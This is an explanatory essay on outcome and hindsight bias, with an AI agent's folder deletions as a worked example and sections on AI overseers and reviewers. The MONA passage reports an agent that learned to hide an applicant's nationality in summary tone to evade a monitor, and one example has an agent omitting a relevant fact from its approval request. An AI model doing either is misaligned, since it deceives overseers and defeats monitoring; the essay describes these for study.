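# Outcome bias: judging decisions whose results were partly luck

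## What makes a decision good when luck affects the result

Outcome bias is the tendency to let a result affect how we judge a decision, even when the result was luck and reveals nothing new about how well the person chose. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that people rated a physician's choice of a risky operation lower when told that the patient had died than when told that the operation had succeeded, although the odds were the same. Hindsight bias is a related tendency for people who know that something happened to judge it more foreseeable, or more inevitable, than people who don't know. Both biases matter wherever someone reviews a decision after the fact, as courts do in malpractice suits and voters do at elections. They also matter for artificial intelligence now that companies let AI systems act on their behalf and then have to judge whether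 an action, or a person's approval of it, was a mistake.

The warning against judging decisions by their results is old. Antoine Arnauld complained in 1662 that people "fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom", and the psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that the grade of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Baron and Hershey open their paper with both remarks. Poker players disparagingly call the mistake "resulting", according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transportation officials.

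A reviewer who sets results aside can instead grade decision quality, which is how good a choice was given what the decision maker could know and do at the time. Only decision-time information counts, meaning everything the decision maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, before choosing.

### Stakes, odds and the break-even chance

Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, is freeing up storage space at a software company. It finds a folder of old backups and can delete it or leave it alone. If nobody uses the folder, deleting it saves a little money, worth +1. If a running service still needs it, deleting it breaks the service and engineers spend a day repairing it, worth -10. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0.

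The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general recipe: multiply the value of each outcome by the probability of that outcome if one takes the action, then add up the products. With p for the chance that the deletion fails:

expected value of deleting = (1 - p) × 1 + p × (-10) = 1 - 11p

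Suppose nobody has opened the folder for two years, and 5% of such folders turn out to be in use. Deleting it has an expected value of +0.45. For a folder that someone opened last month, the chance of failure might be 20%, which gives an expected value of -1.2. If p is the chance of failure, the expected value is 1 - 11p, so deletion breaks even at p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. A decision is sound if its expected value when it was made was higher than that of the best alternative, and unsound if it was lower. If the only alternative is to leave the folder alone, deleting the old folder is sound and deleting the recent one is unsound.

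Deleting the recent folder will probably cause no trouble, but it is still a bad bet. The National Academies guide describes a poker player's correct decision as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. This rule works when a win and a loss are about the same size. Here a loss is ten times the size of a win, so an 80% chance of success is not enough.

It is also not enough to rank the outcomes from best to worst, because the right choice can depend on how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Under one set of values, taking an umbrella is better than leaving it at home, with an expected value of 5 against 4. Under another set with the same ranking of outcomes, taking it is worse, at 4 against 4.4. Likewise, if a broken service counted as a loss of 25 instead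 of 10, the break-even chance would fall to 1/26, about 3.8%, and deleting the old folder would become unsound.

The alternatives matter as much as the stakes. Suppose the agent could instead move the folder to cheap storage for a month, gaining 0.8 if nobody needed it and losing 1 if somebody did. At a 5% risk that somebody needed it, that option would be worth 0.71. Deleting the folder outright would be worth only 0.45, so it would be the wrong choice.

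In *Logic*, the 1662 book that contains the complaint about fortune and wisdom, Arnauld and Nicole already stated the rule that people should weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. In their example, ten men stake a crown each and one man takes the pot. Each player has one chance of winning nine crowns against nine chances of losing one, so the expected value is zero and the game is fair. They also tell of a princess who had heard of people crushed by a falling roof and would not enter a house until she had its roof inspected. She considered only the size of the harm, as would someone who forbade every deletion because a failure loses ten times what a success gains. That person would give up 0.45 on average with every old folder.

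Judging a decision by its chance of failure requires choosing which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several readings of probability: a person's own confidence, the objective chance, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Grading by the agent's own confidence would excuse an agent that was confident for no reason. Using objective chance risks blaming the agent for facts that nobody could have known, since the folder either was in use or was not. Warranted belief fits decision quality best, because it is the chance of failure supported by the information available at the time.

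That information includes what the agent could reasonably have found out, and the same arithmetic can be used to work out how much effort is reasonable. Suppose half the folders the agent comes across are old and half are recent, and it has not checked when anyone last opened this one. Deleting the folder without checking has a 12.5% chance of failure and an expected value of -0.375. Checking the date first, and deleting only old folders, has an expected value of 0.225, minus the value of the effort spent checking. An agent that deletes without checking has therefore decided badly even when the folder turns out to be an old one that nobody misses. If the effort of checking were worth more than 0.225, the best choice would be to leave the folder alone without checking.

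### Why one result sorts decisions badly

Because luck also affects the result, a sound decision can end badly and an unsound one can end well. Reviewers go wrong in these two cases, not when soundness and result match. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* gives the example of someone who applies for a job they really want and does not get it. Applying was still right, and they should do it again if a similar job comes up. Arnauld and Nicole give an example of the opposite case, a lottery whose organizer usually keeps a tenth of the money. Each ticket is worth less than it costs when it is bought, so buying one is an unsound decision even for the person who wins.

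For the folders, the four combinations come out like this:

| Decision | Ends well (+1) | Ends badly (-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: delete at a 5% risk, expected value +0.45 | 95 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Unsound: delete at a 20% risk, expected value -1.2 | 80 in 100 | 20 in 100 |

A reviewer who judges 100 sound and 100 unsound deletions by whether they ended well would classify 95 of the sound ones correctly but only 20 of the unsound ones. That is 115 out of 200, or 57.5%, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin.

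When the agent is more careful, grading its decisions by their results can be less accurate than assuming they were all sound. Suppose 900 of 1,000 deletions are sound. About 65 deletions will fail, including 45 of the sound ones. Grading by result gets 875 of the 1,000 right, while calling every deletion sound gets 900 right. A reviewer who can see when someone last opened each folder can sort all 1,000 correctly without knowing the results.

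More results make it easier to judge whether a decision was sound, but only slowly. A hundred sound deletions, of old folders, gain 45 on average, while a hundred unsound ones, of recent folders, lose 120. But a single failure outweighs nine successes, so a run of ten sound deletions ends in a net loss about 40% of the time. A run of ten unsound deletions has no failures about 11% of the time.

Those figures assume that the folders fail independently, and the usual long-run argument for expected value also assumes independence. According to that argument, someone who repeats a bet many times will almost certainly have an average gain close to its expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections. People make many important choices only once or a few times. Repeated choices can also be linked, as when ten folders that belong to the same service all fail together.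 Even with many independent repetitions, the average gain is not guaranteed to be close to the expected value. Defenders of the theory also derive expected-utility maximization from axioms about consistent preference, but philosophers dispute those axioms too.

A reviewer only has to say which standard applies, not settle which theory of rational choice is correct. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) takes expected utility as its standard, without defending it as the one correct theory, and measures how closely a decision maker's choices follow it. Helzner tried the method on two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to choose between insurance claims and between gambles on urns. The measure depends on whether their choices respond to probabilities and stakes, and it needs no record of outcomes. Helzner argues that scoring by realized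 outcomes is defensible only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

### Who knew what

The person judging a decision rarely has the same information as the person or system that made it. Baron and Hershey divide the information about possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes. Actor Information is what only the decision maker knew when choosing. Judge Information is what only the judge knows when evaluating the decision, and it normally includes the result. Joint Information is what both knew.

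The division matters because people can have good reason to take a result into account. Suppose the log shows that the agent deleted a folder and that a service then broke, but not when anyone last opened the folder. The agent saw that date, so it is Actor Information. Failures are four times as common after deleting recently opened folders as after deleting old ones, so the reviewer is right to suspect that this one was opened recently. If the reviewer lowers the grade, an experimenter has no grounds for calling that bias.

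If the log includes the date and shows that nobody had opened the folder for two years, the failure is no longer evidence about anything the agent knew. The reviewer already knows that such deletions fail 5% of the time, so lowering the grade because this one failed can only be a mistake. A fair test of outcome bias therefore has to leave Actor Information (relevant facts that only the decision maker knows) empty. Baron and Hershey gave their participants the odds and told them that the decision maker had no further relevant information. The result was the only relevant thing the participants knew and the decision maker did not.

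Outside an experiment, Judge Information usually contains more than the result. After an outage, engineers write up which service failed and why, and a reviewer who reads their report learns about connections between systems that the agent may have had no means of seeing. The agent may have been able to find some of those facts with a quick search. The three classes depend on what people actually knew, so they don't separate out facts that the agent lacked but could have looked up. A fair grade has to count such facts as decision-time information, so the reviewer has to consider how much effort the agent would have needed to find each fact in the report.

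### Agents, overseers and reviewers

AI oversight adds another decision maker, the overseer, which is a person or model that approves, rejects or scores an agent's actions before anyone knows their results. A reviewer, also a person or model, grades decisions afterwards. A review of an agent's actions or an overseer's approvals is called an audit. When a deletion goes wrong, the reviewer has two decisions to grade, the agent's proposal and the overseer's approval, and the grades may differ. If the agent saw that someone had used the folder last month but left this out of its request, the proposal was unsound, though the approval may have been reasonable.

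All these roles appear in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's coding agent. Under manual review, the user is the overseer and approves or rejects individual commands before they run. In auto mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, makes these decisions instead. Users approve 97% of the prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic also audited sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The harm can depend partly on luck, but the user's request was available to read before the action ran.

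In another Anthropic test of overseers, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked it in 89% of the same cases. The approvals were errors even though they caused no harm, because the danger was visible in the prompt.

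An overseer's approval is a forecast, and developers can use it as a reward when they train an agent. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, more usually includes rewards for results. Deleting an old folder then earns +1 or -10, depending on luck, whereas an overseer who scored the deletion in advance and judged the odds correctly would give it +0.45 every time. Over many thousands of training attempts the luck averages out, so rewarding results does less damage in training than in a review of a single decision. More attempts don't average out an overseer's misjudgment, and someone who wrongly believes that recent folders carry a 5% risk will keep approving their deletion until failures accumulate and somebody counts them.

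Besides luck, another reason to keep results out of a reward is that an agent may learn to produce good-looking results by means nobody intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this concern with a training method in which the agent learns only from the reward for its current step. That reward includes the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, which the overseer must make without observing what the step led to.

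In one experiment, an agent summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It did not do this under MONA, which rewarded summaries using an advance estimate. When the researchers replaced that estimate with a score from an actual outcome, the loan decision a fixed model made from the summary, the agent encoded nationality again.

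Approval in advance can penalize good decisions that the overseer doesn't yet understand, as Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with a game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol with the help of move 37 in the second game, which top players at first took for a blunder and later understood to be brilliant. A human overseer scoring that move before the game ended would probably have given it a low score, and an agent trained on such scores would have been unlikely to learn it.

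## Outcome bias: the same decision graded by its result

In an experiment, outcome bias is the difference between a decision's average grade after a good result and its average grade after a bad one, when reviewers already know everything the decision maker could have known. For example, if reviewers know from the log that deleting a folder had a 5% risk of breaking a service, those who learn that the service broke should give the same grades as those who learn that nothing went wrong.

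Experimenters can measure the gap between the grades a decision gets after a success and after a failure without knowing the correct grade, as long as they keep everything except the result the same. But they can't tell from the gap alone whether the failure made one group too harsh or the success made the other too generous.

The definition covers how people rate the decision, not how much they blame someone for the harm. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Baron and Hershey point out that "responsible" can refer to how much punishment someone deserves, and that punishing worse consequences more severely can make sense. A 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb had a different problem. Nurses read about a colleague who left a bed rail down, after which the patient either fell out of bed or came to no harm. Readers might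 infer from a fall that the patient had been restless, which the nurse on duty could have seen.

To avoid both problems, Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the thinking behind a decision and stated the odds. Stating the odds also helps separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, because a reviewer who doesn't know them might mark a decision down after concluding that the bad result was likely all along.

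### Baron and Hershey's five experiments

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania graded 15 medical decisions on a scale from -3, for an incorrect and inexcusable decision, to 3, for a clearly correct one whose opposite would be inexcusable. In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop work he enjoys. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. Students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and -0.05 when they read that the man died. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.00 for success and 0.75 for death.

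Baron and Hershey chose the 8% risk of death after pilot tests, to make the decision look difficult. Judged only by expected years of life, the operation is clearly the better choice. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, it gives a 92% chance of 15 more years, an average of 13.8, compared with 10 years without it. Someone who especially feared dying at 55 could still reasonably refuse. The students could therefore reasonably disagree about the operation, but the man's death gave them no new reason to disagree.

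Across seven pairs of cases, students graded the successful version an average of 0.70 higher than the failed one. They gave the successful version the higher grade in 44% of the comparisons, the failed version in 9%, and both the same grade in 46%. Each student graded both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably reduced the measured effect.

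The gap between ratings after good and bad results was widest where the physician could not have chosen better. A patient was equally likely to have either of two diseases, and the physician had to choose between two diagnostic tests. The tests made different kinds of mistakes, but with either one the patient had a 59% chance of successful treatment. Participants still rated the choice of test more than a point lower when the operation that followed failed. In another pair of cases, about ordering a test too inaccurate to be worth using, the result made almost no difference to the ratings.

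After the experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they ought to take results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still given higher grades after successes. Four of the eight said they had not taken results into account, but the gaps between their grades after successes and after failures ranged from 0.29 to 1.43.

The second experiment repeated the surgery cases with 41 people and a finer scale, from -30 to 30. The average gap was about 5 points when a physician chose surgery and about 4 when the patient did. New cases described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer. Her physician would treat her immediately only if that chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Of 1,000 such women, 40 with cancer and 190 without it would test positive, so a positive result would raise the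 chance of cancer only to about 17%. Because no result could change the treatment, the X-ray was not worth its cost and risk.

The result affected participants' grades here too, by 3.5 points on average, but they made a larger mistake about the decision itself. They gave the physician who ordered the useless X-ray 11.2 even when the woman turned out to have cancer, and gave the physician who rightly skipped it -1.0 even when she was healthy. Hiding the results would have made their grades more consistent, but it would not have corrected their view of which physician had chosen well.

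A reader of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than the description says, so Baron and Hershey used gambles in their third experiment and told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel decided every result. In one gamble, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and -6.5 when he lost. The average gap across four such win-lose pairs was 9.9 points.

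When the man turned the gamble down, he still learned what it would have paid. His decision to take the $200 was rated 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Across four pairs of this kind, the average gap was 5.0, about half the gap for results the decision maker experienced. People rarely find out what the other choice would have led to in medicine, but they could easily find out with a backup folder. If an agent rightly leaves a recently opened folder alone because deleting it carries a 20% risk, its caution will turn out to have been unnecessary 80% of the time.

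In the fourth experiment, 29 people also predicted the physician's future competence, giving a score from 0 to 100 that prospective patients could use. The instructions said that hospital staff performed the operations and that the physician had no control over who did. Baron and Hershey discarded ratings from anyone who thought that results should count. Among the rest, a good result raised the grade for the decision by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale and the prediction of competence by 3.4 points out of 100. These effects are small, and people gave both physicians the same competence score in 62% of pairs. Still, a patient who relied on such scores would sometimes choose a physician because the physician had been lucky.

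In the fifth experiment, people had a way to recognize good decisions, but it led to the opposite judgment from the results. The participants were 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision-making. Each imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win them $20 each, and a black card nothing. The ordinary deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, while the mystery deck had an unknown mix. The other student chose one deck for the first draw and the other deck for the second, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after reading this, the participants stated how much money they would accept, or pay, to let the same student make two more choices.

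| First deck and results | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

When the student began with the mystery deck, the loser made the better second choice. The student put the first card back and reshuffled. If every mix of cards was equally likely at the start, drawing a red card raises the chance of drawing red again to about two thirds, and drawing a black card lowers the chance of red to about one third. Switching to the ordinary deck, where the chance was one half, therefore lowered the winner's chance of drawing red and raised the loser's. The participants nevertheless became more willing to rely on the winner and less willing to rely on the loser.

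Few participants gave the result as their reason. Many who read about a loss criticized the student for choosing a deck nobody knew anything about, although the winning student had chosen the same deck. Only one participant whose willingness moved with the result cited the result, writing that the student "still beat the odds". Each participant in this experiment saw only one version, so none can have taken a contrast between good and bad results as a hint that results should matter.

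### Larger samples

Baron and Hershey's experiments were small, and most of their participants came from one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each person read only one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed.

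The physician's decision received an average grade of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, on the original scale from -3 to 3. The patient's decision received 1.76 and 0.90. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the grades gives an effect size, called Cohen's d, of 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. In Baron and Hershey's study, the same two comparisons gave effect sizes of 0.53 and 0.21.

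Several changes could have enlarged the effect. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an answer from another. Participants also had to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could grade the decision. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this question may have drawn participants' attention to the result or made them think they should use it. The replication confirms the bias in this one scenario but gives a poor estimate of its size elsewhere.

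People also disagreed much more in their grades after failures. For the physician's decision, the standard deviation was 1.55 when the patient died and 0.84 after a success.

When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether people should take the outcome into account, most participants said yes. The average answer was above 4 out of 5 in all four groups, and only 44 people, about 6%, said the outcome definitely or probably should not count. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96), a d of 0.64. This estimate is imprecise because the group is so small, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08.

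Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey questioned had given the opposite answer. Aiyer and colleagues asked people who had just graded a decision, and some may have been justifying their grade. Others may have thought "the outcome" included the outcomes the physician could foresee, which ought to count. But if even half of the participants meant what they said, many people who grade by results are following a rule they would defend, and telling them they have a bias may not persuade them to stop.

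*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a still larger sample of 2,058 people in the United States. The bypass question was one of about 500 they answered. The average grade was 1.66 in the success version and 0.88 in the failure version. When the same people answered the same version again at least two weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

The two versions described different decisions. The operation kills 8% of patients in the success version but only 2% in the failure version. The questionnaire files also differ on life expectancy after the operation, which is 70 in *Block: Outcome bias - success* and 75 in *Block: Outcome bias - failure*, although the paper's appendix gives 70 for both. By the calculation used above, the operation offered 13.8 more years on average in the success version and 19.6 in the failure version, so the physician whose patient died got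 the lower grade for the better decision.

Test designers sometimes create this kind of mismatch on purpose. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, a review that also proposes new tests, pairs good results with quite bad decisions so that a preference for good decisions can't be mistaken for outcome bias. The mismatch makes the gap in Toubia and colleagues' data harder to explain without outcome bias, since anyone grading by the odds would have preferred the decision that ended in death. But the gap of 0.78 may understate the bias, because any credit people gave the unlucky physician for the better odds would have narrowed it.

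The same caution applies to the study's simulated participants. Toubia and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, each person's answers to other questions and had it answer the bypass question as that person would. The simulated people all approved of the decision, and their ratings did not differ significantly between versions. The failed operation had the better odds, so the lack of a significant gap could mean either that the odds and the result had no effect on the model's answers or that their effects canceled out.

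### Professional reviewers

Intelligence doesn't seem to protect much against outcome bias. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, citing a 2008 study by Stanovich and West, describes the bias as "quite independent of intelligence" when each person sees only one version of a case. Professional experience might help more, since an expert can compare a decision with accepted practice and has less need to rely on the result.

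Anesthesiologists tested their own reviewers for outcome bias. From 1985, a project of their American professional society studied malpractice claims to learn what caused injuries and how often substandard care contributed. Frederick Cheney, one of the project's leaders, explained in the APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* that all of this work depended on the judgment of independent reviewers, so the investigators wanted to know whether those reviewers were biased.

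Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge whether the care had been appropriate. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

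Every patient in these cases was injured, so the study compares bad results with worse ones. The results also leave more room for reasonable inference than a roulette spin does. A case summary can't contain everything the anesthesiologist saw, and a reviewer might take a permanent injury as a sign that, for example, the patient had gone without oxygen for longer than the summary suggests. Some of the difference in reviewers' judgments could therefore come from sensible guesses about missing facts. In an actual malpractice review, such a guess would be sensible only if, among cases with the same record, severe injuries were more common after worse care.

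Medical teachers also rate their trainees' decisions lower when the patient does badly. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* describes a 2023 experiment at Erasmus Medical Center in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners read six cases with ambiguous diagnoses. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient, supervisors gave the trainees' decisions an average of 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones.

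The supervisors also wrote feedback, most of it about the process. They made an average of 2.35 negative points per case after a bad result and 1.80 after a good one, although the reasoning was the same. A written review that discusses only the decision maker's reasoning can still be biased by the result, because the result can affect how hard a reviewer looks for faults and which ones seem worth mentioning.

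PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study in which pilots judged decisions such as continuing an approach when the weather radar showed heavy rain. In one version the plane landed safely, and in the other a downdraft forced the crew into an emergency maneuver. When the result was good, the pilots rated the decision as better and less risky, and said they were more likely to make it themselves. Because the result also changed how risky the decision seemed, hindsight bias may explain part of the effect on their ratings.

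### Do bad results lower grades, or do good results raise them?

Comparing grades after success with grades after failure can't show whether failure lowers grades, success raises them, or both. The difference matters to anyone who reviews many decisions. Of 100 deletions that each have a 5% risk of failure, about 95 will succeed. If failure lowers grades and success doesn't affect them, about five grades will be too low. If success also raises grades, most of the 100 will be too high, and nobody is likely to investigate those because nothing went wrong.

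A study needs a third group that grades the decision without learning the result, which neither Baron and Hershey's medical cases nor the replication had. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) asked 46 parents of young children to grade other parents' decisions from 1 (worst possible) to 7 (best possible). In each of four stories, parents rejected an authority figure's advice. The participants graded each story with a good result, a bad result and no result, over two sessions a week apart.

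| Decision about | Bad result | No result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational sports | 2.85 | 3.61 | 5.20 |
| Starting school | 3.22 | 4.37 | 5.00 |
| Car sickness | 3.00 | 4.39 | 4.83 |
| Vaccination | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.76 |

On average across the four stories, a bad result lowered the grade by 0.85 and a good one raised it by 0.76, but the effects varied widely between stories. Only the bad result had a statistically significant effect in the school and car-sickness stories, and only the good result did in the vaccination story. Both had significant effects in the sports story, where the good result's effect was about twice as large as the bad one's.

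Damnjanović and colleagues had expected bad results to have the stronger effect throughout, as they would if losses weigh more heavily than gains. The scale may partly explain why this did not hold in every story. In each one, the larger change was toward the end of the scale with more room. Parents already gave the refusal to vaccinate a grade close to the minimum, so a bad result could hardly lower it. With only four stories, this explanation is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that bad results always have the stronger effect.

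Plaum and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked 191 physicians, most of them in emergency medicine, to rate the care in four cases. For each case, some physicians read that it ended well, some read that it ended badly, and some weren't told how it ended. In three of the cases, those who read about a bad ending gave lower ratings than the others. In the fourth, where the researchers had designed the care of a patient with a headache to be excellent, ratings were similar whatever the ending.

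The headache case and the vaccination story are at opposite ends of the scale, but in both, reviewers had little doubt about the quality of the decision, and the result had a correspondingly small effect. Baron and Hershey picked the risk in the bypass case to make the choice look difficult, and the supervisors at Erasmus read about ambiguous diagnoses. Experiments that use hard cases probably find larger gaps than a reviewer would show over a year of mostly routine decisions. But organizations don't usually ask for a careful review when everyone agrees on what the person should have done.

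### Why people do it

Knowing the result of a decision may draw people's attention to the arguments that match it. When a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death becomes the most prominent fact in the case, although everybody knew about it beforehand. Baron and Hershey tested this idea in their second and third experiments by having people rate the importance of considerations such as the possibility that the operation would kill a man who could otherwise live ten more years. They added up the ratings of the considerations in favor of each decision and subtracted the ratings of those against it.

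If results direct attention, this balance should be more favorable after a good result. It was for physicians' decisions to operate and for gambles that the man played, but not reliably for patients' decisions to have surgery, decisions about cancer tests, or gambles that the man turned down. People showed outcome bias in all of those cases, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

The replication contains another hint that results affect which arguments come to mind. Aiyer and colleagues had participants explain their grades, and some said the physician should have let the patient decide, an objection that applies equally whether the patient lives or dies. Of those who read about the physician's decision, 29 raised ethical concerns of this kind after a failure and 16 after a success.

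People may also be misapplying a useful rule, which is to treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. The rule is reasonable when they know little about how the decision was made, but they may keep using it out of habit when they have all the facts. Some of Baron and Hershey's participants openly defended the rule, and the large majority in the replication who wanted outcomes to count may have had it in mind. In both studies, people who rejected the rule still gave lower grades after failures, so not everyone was applying it deliberately. They may have followed it without noticing, but we can't tell from the grades alone whether this habit or one of the other explanations is right.

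A good result may also make a choice look like what most people would do. In the replication, people who read about a success were more inclined to think most others would also go ahead with the operation. Aiyer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about 15% of the outcome bias, but they had not planned that analysis in advance and advise against reading much into it.

Another explanation is that people treat luck as a personal trait. Baron and Hershey mention a 1975 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked the number themselves. One of Baron and Hershey's own participants wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". If such beliefs were the main cause, results should affect predictions about a physician at least as much as grades for a past decision. In the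 fourth experiment, they affected predictions less, relative to the length of the scale. Results shifted ratings of future competence by 3.4 points out of 100 and ratings of the decision by 2.9 out of 60. Baron and Hershey didn't test the explanation directly, though, and the students who preferred to let the winning card player choose again may have been thinking this way.

Finally, participants may not believe what the experimenter tells them. A participant who reads that 8% of patients die may still suspect that this patient was unusually frail and that the physician could see it. The patient's death would then be evidence against the physician. Baron and Hershey accept that this may have happened in their experiments, but they still regard it as a bias if the participant has no good reason to doubt what they were told.

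Suppose a reader suspects that the 8% is an average, and that half of the patients really face a 2% risk and half a 14% risk, with physicians able to tell the two groups apart. The reader should then estimate this patient's risk at 12.5% after a death and 7.6% after a success. Even at 12.5%, the operation would offer about 13 more years of life on average, compared with 10 without it. Counting only years of life, the risk would have to exceed 33% for the operation to be the wrong choice. Someone who puts extra weight on avoiding an early death would set a lower limit, but a modest suspicion about the patient is still far from enough to make a good decision a bad one.

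The *Twin-2K-500* data are even harder to explain by disbelief in the stated risk. If the 2% in the failure version were an average of patients with no risk and patients with a 4% risk, a death would show that this patient's risk was 4%, which is still half the 8% that the successful physician accepted. Participants have even less reason to doubt the odds of a roulette wheel, yet roulette produced one of the larger gaps in the original experiments.

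Disbelief also predicts that when failures are rare, grades will fall after a failure but barely rise after a success, because a suspicious reader learns much more from the failure. In the example, a death raised the estimated risk by 4.5 percentage points, while a success lowered it by 0.4. The physicians' ratings fit this prediction, but the parents' grades for the sports decision do not, unless the parents had expected that decision to turn out badly. A sharper test would state the odds, vary them from rare failure to rare success, and include a group that never learns the result.

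## Hindsight bias: results that look foreseeable once known

Baron and Hershey told their participants the odds, but reviewers outside an experiment usually have to estimate the odds themselves, after learning the outcome. A log might show that an overseer approved the deletion of a folder nobody had opened for two years, but not that 5% of such folders turn out to be in use. A reviewer who knows that the deletion broke a service is likely to overestimate the chance of failure.

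In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) illustrate the bias with a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama wins in November, the voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%. Learning from the result makes sense when preparing for the next election, but using the result to judge what anybody could have known in August is a mistake.

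### Fischhoff's experiments

Research on the bias began with a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about, followed by four possible endings. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. There were only about 12,000 Gurkas, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and most of the British commanders, who were used to war on the plains, suffered minor defeats. Other passages were about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and about two patients in psychotherapy.

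Some students read only the passage. The rest, in four groups, also read a final sentence announcing one of the endings as what had really happened. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage. These are the average estimates for the Gurka war from one set of students, with 20 in each group:

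| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, with 24 such comparisons in all, and the announced ending seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Announcing an ending roughly doubled its estimated odds. The odds of unlikely endings grew by a larger factor than those of likely ones. Part of that pattern may be an artifact, because Fischhoff divided by the starting odds, so a starting estimate that happened to be too low would make the increase look bigger.

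The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at an average of 5.78 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.11 among students who read that the Gurkas had won and 4.28 among those who read no ending. Someone reading a log after an outage may likewise now see one line as a warning.

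It is hard to prove that any of these students made a mistake, because nobody knows the true chance of a British victory in 1814, and a reader might learn something about the war from the ending, such as how much the extremes of heat and cold mattered. In his other two experiments, Fischhoff asked what people think when they don't know the ending, which he could check.

In one of them, 80 students read an ending and then tried to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that ending still averaged 9.2 points higher than those of students who had never read one. In the other, students guessed how students at other universities, who didn't know the ending, had answered. Guessers who knew the ending gave estimates 8.7 points higher than guessers who didn't. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8, so trying to set the ending aside did little to reduce the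 bias.

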